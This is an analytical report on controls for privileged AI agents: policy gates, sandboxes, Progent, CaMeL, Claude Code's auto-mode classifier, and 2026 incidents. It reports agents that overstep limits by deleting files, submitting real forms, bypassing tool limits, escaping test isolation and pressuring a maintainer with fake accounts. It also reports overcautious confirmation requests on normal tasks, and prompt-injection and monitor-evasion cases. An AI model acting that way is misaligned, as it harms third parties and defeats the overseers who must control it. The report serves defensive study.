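The coding agents that deleted live systems could each choose a destructive command and run it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026), an independent researcher, tested assigning those steps to separate programs. Jing put four roles between an agent and a Windows computer, then tried more than 200 dangerous or dishonest actions against them. Far fewer attacks got through, although an ordinary Windows feature accounted for much of the improvement.

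### Four roles and one deletion

The design takes its name from imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Jing added an auditor, which makes four roles:

- The planner drafts each action.
- The policy gate compares the action with fixed rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny".
- The executor carries out the action, but only after checking the approval again.
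- The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

"Ask" refers the action to a person. If nobody answers within a set time, the system refuses it.

The planner can submit either an ordinary command or a typed request. A typed request has separate fields for the operation (which must come from a fixed list), the file's full path, and any settings. The gate can compare these fields with its rules directly, whereas it must first determine what an ordinary command would do.

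Suppose an agent tidying a sales folder proposes to delete an old file called march.csv, and the rules require a person to decide on every deletion in that folder.

1. The planner writes a typed request to delete march.csv and saves the short script that will do it.
2. The gate finds the matching rule and returns "ask". It also computes a hash of the script and records it in the log.
3. A person reads the request and approves it. The approval covers only a script with that hash, and it works only once.
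4. The executor computes the hash again and looks in the log for any earlier use of the approval. If the hash matches and the approval is unused, it records the approval as used and runs the script.
5. The executor logs the result. The auditor later reads the log and would report, for example, an approval with no result.

If march.csv were a protected file, the gate would return "deny" at step 2 and the request would go no further.

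Checking the hash stops the agent from getting approval for a harmless script and then editing it to delete the whole folder. The single-use rule stops it from reusing the approval next month, when a new file may have the same name. But the hash covers only the script, not the file it deletes. If a colleague saves new data to march.csv after the approval, the script will still pass the check and delete the new data.

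*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes an approval that covers more details. In its example, an agent sends an invoice to a manager, and the approval names the recipient, channel, user, session and invoice version. If any of these changes, the program that sends the email rejects the request.

Jing assumed that the agent might be the attacker, either because someone had hijacked it or because it was pursuing a goal of its own. The gate, its rules and the log are therefore stored where the agent cannot write. The whole system is 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, short enough for a person to read in full, as a reference monitor must be.

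### Telling the model to ask first

A simpler safeguard is to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and tested each on 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of bypass attempts, which are forbidden actions disguised to get past the rules.

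These figures need careful interpretation because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, pessimistically assuming that the agent would approve its own request. The models had been told to ask for approval, so some of the 78.1% were following that instruction.

The counting method does not explain the whole result. GPT-6 Astra chose to execute in 67.3% of its calls and to ask in the rest. Only a fifth of the cases were normal tasks, so even if it executed all of those, it must have executed at least 59% of the others without asking. Jing found that one model treated "please execute this" as authorisation.

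The other two models were often too cautious with normal tasks. Claude asked for confirmation in 28.0% of those calls and DeepSeek in 62.7%. The models were also inconsistent. Even with the randomness setting at zero, repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. A gate with fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same request.

### Results for the gate and the sandbox

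Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases to test the four-role system:

- 54 normal tasks, to measure false denials
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 bypass attempts
- 31 attempts to change an action after approval, or to forge or reuse an approval
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file

Jing compared eight versions of the system, most of which added protections to an earlier one. The table shows the five versions most useful for comparison. It leaves out five bypass attempts that could not have run on the computer under any version.

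| Version | Bypass attempts that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% (51) | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% (36) | 0% |
| Same, with a file check before execution | 30.8% (36) | 0% |
| Same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% (9) | 11.1% (6 of 54) |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files and other resources a program can use. It stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that the full architecture missed. The gate has to recognise a dangerous request from its description, so a well-disguised request can get past it. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in rules that match the wording of an action. The sandbox acts when a program tries to change a file, however the agent worded the command.

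Jing acknowledges that crediting the four roles with the whole improvement would be misleading. But no version used the sandbox alone, so the results cannot show whether a company with a good sandbox still needs the gate. A practical reason to keep both is that a sandbox gives important files no extra protection inside the folder where the agent is allowed to work.

A version that accepted only typed requests let through 22.2% of bypass attempts, but only 18 attempts could be written as typed requests, which is too few for a firm comparison. Typed requests probably suit an agent that only pays invoices better than a coding agent, which needs many different commands.

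Openly dangerous operations got less attention than the bypass attempts, but the results were worse. The deployed version's "false allow" rate was 23.0% (17 of 74 cases). This rate also counts "ask" as permission, so an attentive person could have stopped some of these operations.

The false denials came from a mismatch between the two controls. The gate allowed work in both the temporary folder and the working folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the working folder. The gate refused no normal tasks. An initial simulation put the false-denial rate at 20.4%, until Jing found that it had treated five harmless reads as writes. At a rate of 11.1%, an agent that takes 200 similar actions a day would be wrongly refused about 22 times, enough to tempt its users to switch the sandbox off. Giving both controls the same list of folders should prevent some of these refusals.

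### Swapped scripts, reused approvals and lost log entries

Jing's first version tied each approval to the request, not the script. In a live test with a decoy file, two of seven attempts to alter the action after approval deleted the decoy. Once the executor checked the script's hash just before running it, none of the seven ran. Across the benchmark, the system blocked 90.3% of post-approval changes with this check, compared with 61.3% without it. The check did not affect the bypass rate, because the bypass attempts changed nothing after approval.

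A later version still blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse approvals. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The fault had been hard to see because the log entry for a reused approval looked normal. Because of another bug, the system refused two kinds of typed request that it should have processed, which made it seem stricter. Jing found four such defects by running the benchmark and none by reviewing the design.

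The log also lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed this by locking the log so that only one process could write at a time. No entries were lost in repeated tests with up to eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The losses had affected security as well as the historical record, because the executor checks the log to see whether an approval has been used, and a missing entry could make a used approval look unused.

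A long log also slows these checks. Finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds in a log of 50,000 entries, a size that a system making a few hundred decisions a day could reach in a month or two. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut this to less than one millisecond.

Other designs handle the same problems in different ways:

- Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval. Exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials.
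- *ZeroGate* (2026) marks the approval as used, deducts any quota and writes the receipt in a single database transaction. If the computer crashes partway through, the database keeps all three changes or none.
- *Bounded Agents* (2026) refuses an action if the log is unreachable, which is the cautious rule suggested earlier for irreversible payments.

Jing's system failed closed in 87.5% of the fault cases, so some faults still did not lead to a refusal.

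### A benchmark built by the system's author

Jing wrote both the system and its tests. Jing finalized the benchmark before any version ran, which is good practice, but then repaired defects that the benchmark exposed and reported results for the fourth version. Because the system had been revised after failing some of these cases, it would probably do worse against attacks that someone else designed.

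All the tests ran on one Windows computer. Jing tested the prompted models on 150 cases and the gate on all 313, so the results show which performed better more reliably than they show by how much. The experiment also left out agents that collude, although segregation of duties is weakest when the separate parties cooperate.

The 7.7% result comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing checked it by running 94 bypass commands against the real sandbox, and 66 gave a usable result. Five of those 66 (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because none of the five had been predicted to succeed in the simulation. Three deleted files inside the working folder, and leftover files made the fourth unclear. The fifth deleted a decoy outside the working folder with no error message. The sandbox blocked writing outside that folder but not all deletions.

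Even so, there is good evidence that the sandbox helped. Jing ran 88 commands both with the sandbox on and with it off. Of these, 45 took effect only when it was off, and none took effect only when it was on. During an early attempt at this comparison, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A monitor detected the change and Jing restored the file.

### Progent: rules that shrink automatically

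Jing's rules are the same for every task, so they have to be broad. An agent that summarises email does not need to send it, but a general rule may allow sending because other tasks require it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy gate with rules for each task. The gate checks every tool call (a request by the agent to use an outside program) and blocks any that no rule allows.

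In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. This requires three more tools, so Progent asks for approval to add them.
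3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. Progent automatically narrows the rules so that the agent can send Slack messages only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The hidden instruction might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses ordinary logic software to compare each new set of rules with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

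A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

New rules can take effect without approval only if every call they allow was already allowed. A hijacked model can propose a rule for sending email, but cannot put it into effect.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with instructions hidden in the data. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was in use. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The simulated user in these tests approved every request for broader permissions, so the low rates did not depend on careful approval. Rules written at the start and never changed reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of rule updates asked for broader permissions, so a real user would have relatively few requests to read.

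An outside test was much less favourable. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a control similar to CaMeL, described below, for agents that work through a command shell. Neither clearly reduced attack success, and Progent cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data. These results apply only to the adapted versions. The controls probably did poorly partly because a shell is a single tool that accepts almost any text, so rules about tool names and settings have little to check. Jing's typed requests avoid this problem by limiting what the agent can ask for.

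*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people writing them by hand make mistakes. Progent also controls only tool calls, so it does not stop an attacker from making the agent give the user false information.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Progent checks what an agent is about to do. CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes to Google DeepMind, also tracks where the information behind each action came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its design, which would work as follows for the earlier invoice example:

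1. A planning model sees the user's request, "pay the latest invoice from Acme", but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes one payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice and returns those two details. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
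4. Before the payment, the software checks a policy. For example, the account number may have to come from the company's supplier list and not from an email.

A hidden sentence in the invoice cannot add a second payment, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The sentence can still make the second model return a fraudster's account number, which the policy check in step 4 is meant to catch. But that check also blocks payment to an honest new supplier whose account number appears only on the invoice.

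This protection makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policy checks on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code for data it has not seen, and stronger models seem to do this better.

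Policy checks can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The checks blocked every attack but halved task completion, to 37.5%. Ma and Schmid found a smaller drop with SecureClaw, their own design, from 70.1% of ordinary tasks with no defence to 60.8%, although they used an older, smaller model and a wider mix of tasks.

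The loss of usefulness also depends on the kind of work. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the planner prepare for the possible screens in advance, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that similar controls reduce an agent's usefulness more when a task needs more tool calls.

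CaMeL's guarantee also does not extend to agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to three agents. One read job applicants' records from a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. A hidden instruction in the database could not change the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator included the retrieved text in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that text as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

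The solution is to send instructions and data separately and keep the record of where the data came from. In tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero and lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The same failure could occur in any system that divides duties among agents. If one agent's output becomes another's trusted instruction, an attacker who deceives the first can control both.

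### What fixed rules cannot judge

Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, meaning no forbidden action runs, from overall safety, meaning no harm results. They argue that authorisation security requires fixed rules outside the model, but that these rules are not enough to ensure overall safety.

The best objection to the first half of this argument is that newer models may no longer need such rules. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. A defence that lowers task completion by 13 points seems hard to justify when the attacks already fail without it.

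However, 949 failures are statistically consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 500 malicious emails would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that, in a large test, attackers who adapted to a particular model had some success against every leading model. As in the invoice example, that risk may be acceptable for actions the company can reverse, but probably not for large payments.

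The second half of the argument is harder to dispute. Garby and colleagues built their own agent with data tracking, and planted attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Only a rule banning all payments based on files could have prevented the payment, and it would also have blocked the user's legitimate request.

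Privacy raises the same difficulty. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, point out that a fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from telling an approved one too much. A restaurant-booking service may need the user's name and the time of the meal, but has no reason to receive medical information. Tran and colleagues propose using fixed rules for clear cases and a separate check that considers the purpose of the action for cases that depend on context. Jing also suggests combining the two methods, but did not test the combination.

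A check that takes context into account will usually need a language model, and the same hidden text may fool it. The compromise suggested earlier for AI in plant safety systems would work here too. The model could change "allow" to "ask" or "deny", but never the reverse, so the fixed rules would still apply if an attacker fooled it.

Wu and colleagues note that a valid approval in their system does not establish that the action matches what the person wanted, that the supporting evidence is true or that the outcome will be right. For example, a rule may correctly allow an agent to delete any file in its working folder, including the only copy of a report that someone needs tomorrow.

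## People and models as approvers: Claude Code

When the fixed rules in Jing's system cannot settle a request, the policy gate asks a person. Anthropic, an AI company, has published figures showing that people approve almost all such requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. In 2026 Anthropic began handing most of these decisions to a second model. Either approver adds an independent check only if it catches mistakes the agent makes.

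### Permission prompts and the sandbox

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked for the user's approval before the agent changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026.

Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users,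 though they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

*Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Anthropic's first remedy, a sandbox in which the operating system lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out any password it can read, and an agent that can edit system files could remove the network limit. The agent works without permission prompts inside these limits and asks before going beyond them.

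In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%, so a session that once needed 100 approvals would need 16. The figure doesn't measure prevented harm, but Jing's results suggest that a sandbox also prevents harm.

Data can also leak through an approved server. A researcher showed this with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by hiding instructions and an API key in a file. The agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network limit allowed the upload because its list of approved servers included Anthropic's own. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry any key except the session's own.

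### A second model in place of the user

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, replaces most prompts with a model that screens actions:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as searching files, run without screening. So do edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually undo.
2. Other actions go to a classifier, originally the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its first stage makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
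3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.
4. The agent receives the reason for any block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The block rules also cover the kind of credential search that led to the PocketOS deletion.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One set contained 52 actions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

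| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false denials from about 850 to 40 but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. One option would be to use only the first stage for irreversible actions and accept more false denials there.

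In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier before and after these changes, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were synthetic and malicious, so the 7% does not replace the 17% miss rate for overeager actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend the default to most Claude apps.

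### What other permission systems ask of users

Researchers have proposed many alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let each user set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to reduce the user's work. Six of these accept rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from the user's request or other context, and one predicts them from a few earlier decisions. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", or require structured rules, as Progent does.

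Twelve systems, including Progent, enforce their rules deterministically, without a language model judging each action. Three of them, IsolateGPT, GAAP and PRUDENTIA, make the user's decisions part of enforcement. The software will carry out those decisions reliably, but Claude Code's approval figures are a reason to doubt that users decide well.

None of the 21 systems formally verifies enforcement. That would require a mathematical proof that the code applies the rules correctly to every request. Eleven define their rules with formal methods, and two of those include formal analyses of their designs, but a program can still depart from its design, as Jing's did. Michael and Roesner argue that verification is worth attempting because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent.

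They also examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found that most either asked for approval constantly or left approval to a model that the user could barely control. In the Claude chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting did not always lead to a prompt. Claude created an email draft without asking, and the user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. OpenAI's Codex let users switch its automatic reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

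### Approval through another agent

Dividing duties between agents fails if one agent can get another to do what it may not do itself. Suppose a cleanup agent has no permission to delete databases, but a maintenance agent does:

1. The cleanup agent decides that an old database is in the way.
2. It asks the maintenance agent to delete the database.
3. The maintenance agent treats the message as a valid instruction and deletes it.

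The access rules permitted every step, but nobody with authority over the database approved the deletion. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider language models especially vulnerable to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind a prompt. In a variant, the first agent launches a new agent that has the permission the first one lacks.

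Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that several agents with modest permissions can together carry out an action that none of them was authorised to take. Jing quotes Kovrr's argument that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, whereas agents can do so "by routing through each other". This overstates the difference a little, since two clerks can also agree to approve each other's payments. However, the clerks have to collude deliberately, while an agent only has to carry out another agent's request.

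Claude Code faces this problem because its agent can delegate work to subagents. A subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would appear, so a classifier that saw only the subagent's conversation would treat them as the user's. Anthropic therefore screens each task before the handoff, when the classifier can still tell whether the user asked for the task or the agent came up with it. It screens the subagent's actions again when the work comes back, but this second check only adds a warning and comes after any deletion has happened.

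Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at each handoff and checking authority again at every privileged action. Under that rule, the maintenance agent could not use its own power to delete databases when handling the cleanup agent's request. The drawback is that some delegation exists because the second party has more authority, as when a clerk asks the treasurer to release a payment. The second party then has to decide for itself, using evidence that the first did not supply.

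### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Even if agents cannot route requests through one another, a model that checks another model may have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

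Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. In terms of the earlier formula for shared errors, better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it graded a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

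Random guessing is a lenient baseline for shared errors, since some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this when comparing 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. On its scale, zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is the maximum. Pairs whose ordinary writing followed the most similar patterns scored 0.167 on average, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing a dissimilar checker might therefore reduce shared errors by about half, though the study did not test such a pair in practice.

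Other recent results also suggest that adding models helps less than one might expect:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.
- In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.
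- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions.

The forecasting results probably overstate the problem for approvals, because even good forecasters who have never met will be wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Software engineers had found the same problem with people. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two teams repeated the experiment with coding agents in 2026, and that both found substantial overlap in the failures.

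None of these studies measures how often a model approves another model's destructive command. Ghanem proposes a test that a company could run itself, which divides the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A ratio of one indicates that the checker and the agent err independently. If the checker misses 15% of the agent's errors and 5% of the planted ones, the ratio is three, which indicates that they share blind spots.

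### Making a model checker more independent

Auto mode achieves some kinds of separation and lacks others:

| Condition | What it prevents | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Different training | Both models having learned the same mistake | Weak, because Anthropic trained both |
| Different inputs | One false document or message misleading both | Partial, because the classifier does not receive tool results but does receive the user's messages |
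| No channel to the proposer | The agent persuading the checker | Partial, because Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, but the agent learns why an action failed and can retry |
| No power to execute | A deceived checker causing harm directly | Strong, because the classifier only allows or blocks |

The classifier performed better on the overeager actions when Anthropic left out the agent's explanations and tool results. Without them, however, it sometimes cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one the agent invented.

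Using models with different training helps little if they all rely on the same false evidence. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment, the AI Village, in which agents running models from different companies organised an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

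The user's messages can mislead both models in the same way. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. Anthropic concluded that a check based on the user's intentions can't detect an attack when the instruction comes from the user, and wrote that only limits on files and network connections would have worked. It has since added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve in auto mode, even if the user requests them. Sending secrets outside is one of these actions.

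### The case for a checker that does not tire

Supporters of model checkers reply that a model reads every request and does not get tired, so even an imperfect one is better than a person who clicks "approve" all day. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who did not know what the study was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It then had auto mode check the same commands.

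| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. On these figures, the supporters are right about routine approvals.

The table also shows that requiring a tired person's approval as well as the model's would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the model were also harder for people to catch. The number of approvals is a poor measure of protection, as it was for the Revlon payment, which had three approvers.

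The test may overstate the gap. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. The planted commands were also easier to recognise than many real mistakes, since the original classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users had chosen their own mode, and the model that graded the sessions may have missed some of the same harms as the classifier.

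The classifier's consistency also has a disadvantage, because a command that reliably gets past it can work against every company that uses it. Even a careless person may stop a command that they missed the day before. Suppose agents at a large company attempt 100 overeager, irreversible actions a year. At a 17% miss rate, 17 would get through. That is far fewer than the 86 implied by the testers' rate, but still too many if each one deletes a live database.

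Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Asking for their approval less often would not be enough to make this review reliable, because the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to measure how many they catch. The reviewer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the hosting company's record of which databases are on a disk.

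## AI test environments connected to the internet: the incidents of 2026

When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the hosting company could restore it from a copy. If an agent acts on a stranger's system, the people who launched it usually cannot reverse what it did. They cannot remove a message from someone else's inbox, and they rarely know who has read, copied or acted on it. They can send a correction once they discover the mistake, but that does not undo what the recipient has already done.

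AI companies and government testers ran into this problem repeatedly in 2026 because they often tested agents on the live internet, sometimes without knowing it.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. In the message, which The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes, the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect and the model left the contact fields blank.

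In an automated test, the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

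The instructions listed forbidden actions, an approach Saltzer and Schroeder advised against because omissions are hard to notice. Software that allowed the model only to read pages and follow links would have blocked the form, even though nobody had thought of police tips.

The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to the police timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the delay "unacceptable". Reporting the tip on the day of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days.

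The tip was stopped by the recipient's control, because the site treated it as spam. Officials did not explain why, so Anthropic may have been lucky, as Bangladesh Bank was when the word "Jupiter" held up most of the thieves' payment orders.

### Practice forms and real ones

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described the tip along with other cases from real websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

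Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. Evaluators can therefore reduce the risk by checking that each task can be solved, although real users will also set impossible tasks.

Two of the form submissions happened even though the test designers had considered the danger. In one, an unreleased model had a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In the other, the evaluators told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Both tests relied on the model not to submit a real form that it could still reach.

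### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found such cases by searching transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. These searches are a detective control, and their use in 2026 shows that they can miss a lot.

The search began after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). METR, an independent evaluator, found that the isolation between agents had also failed and that about 1,200 agents assumed to be separate had been exchanging messages.

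Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The review missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed:

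1. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.
2. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%.
3. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The October cases were milder and came to light as Anthropic extended its review beyond cybersecurity tests.

The affected organisations did not reliably detect the incidents either. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of those Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Withdrawing the package from the registry would not have removed it from those machines.

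In all four incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because a testing partner had misconfigured the environment. SC Media also reports that Irregular, a company that builds such tests, traced the incidents its customers publicly disclosed to one fault in one scenario. A single supplier's mistake can therefore cause failures at several AI companies.

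### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It wanted to learn what an attacker could do with them, so it gave them an attacker's tools and turned off some of the safety filters that normally block hacking.

From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents made 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

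In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI's security team found out on 28 July, the last of the four days, when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

The challenges had been set up incorrectly and had no apparent solution, which AISI believes pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The instructions also did not prohibit deceiving people. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models needed such a prohibition after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend.

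### Replaying the attack

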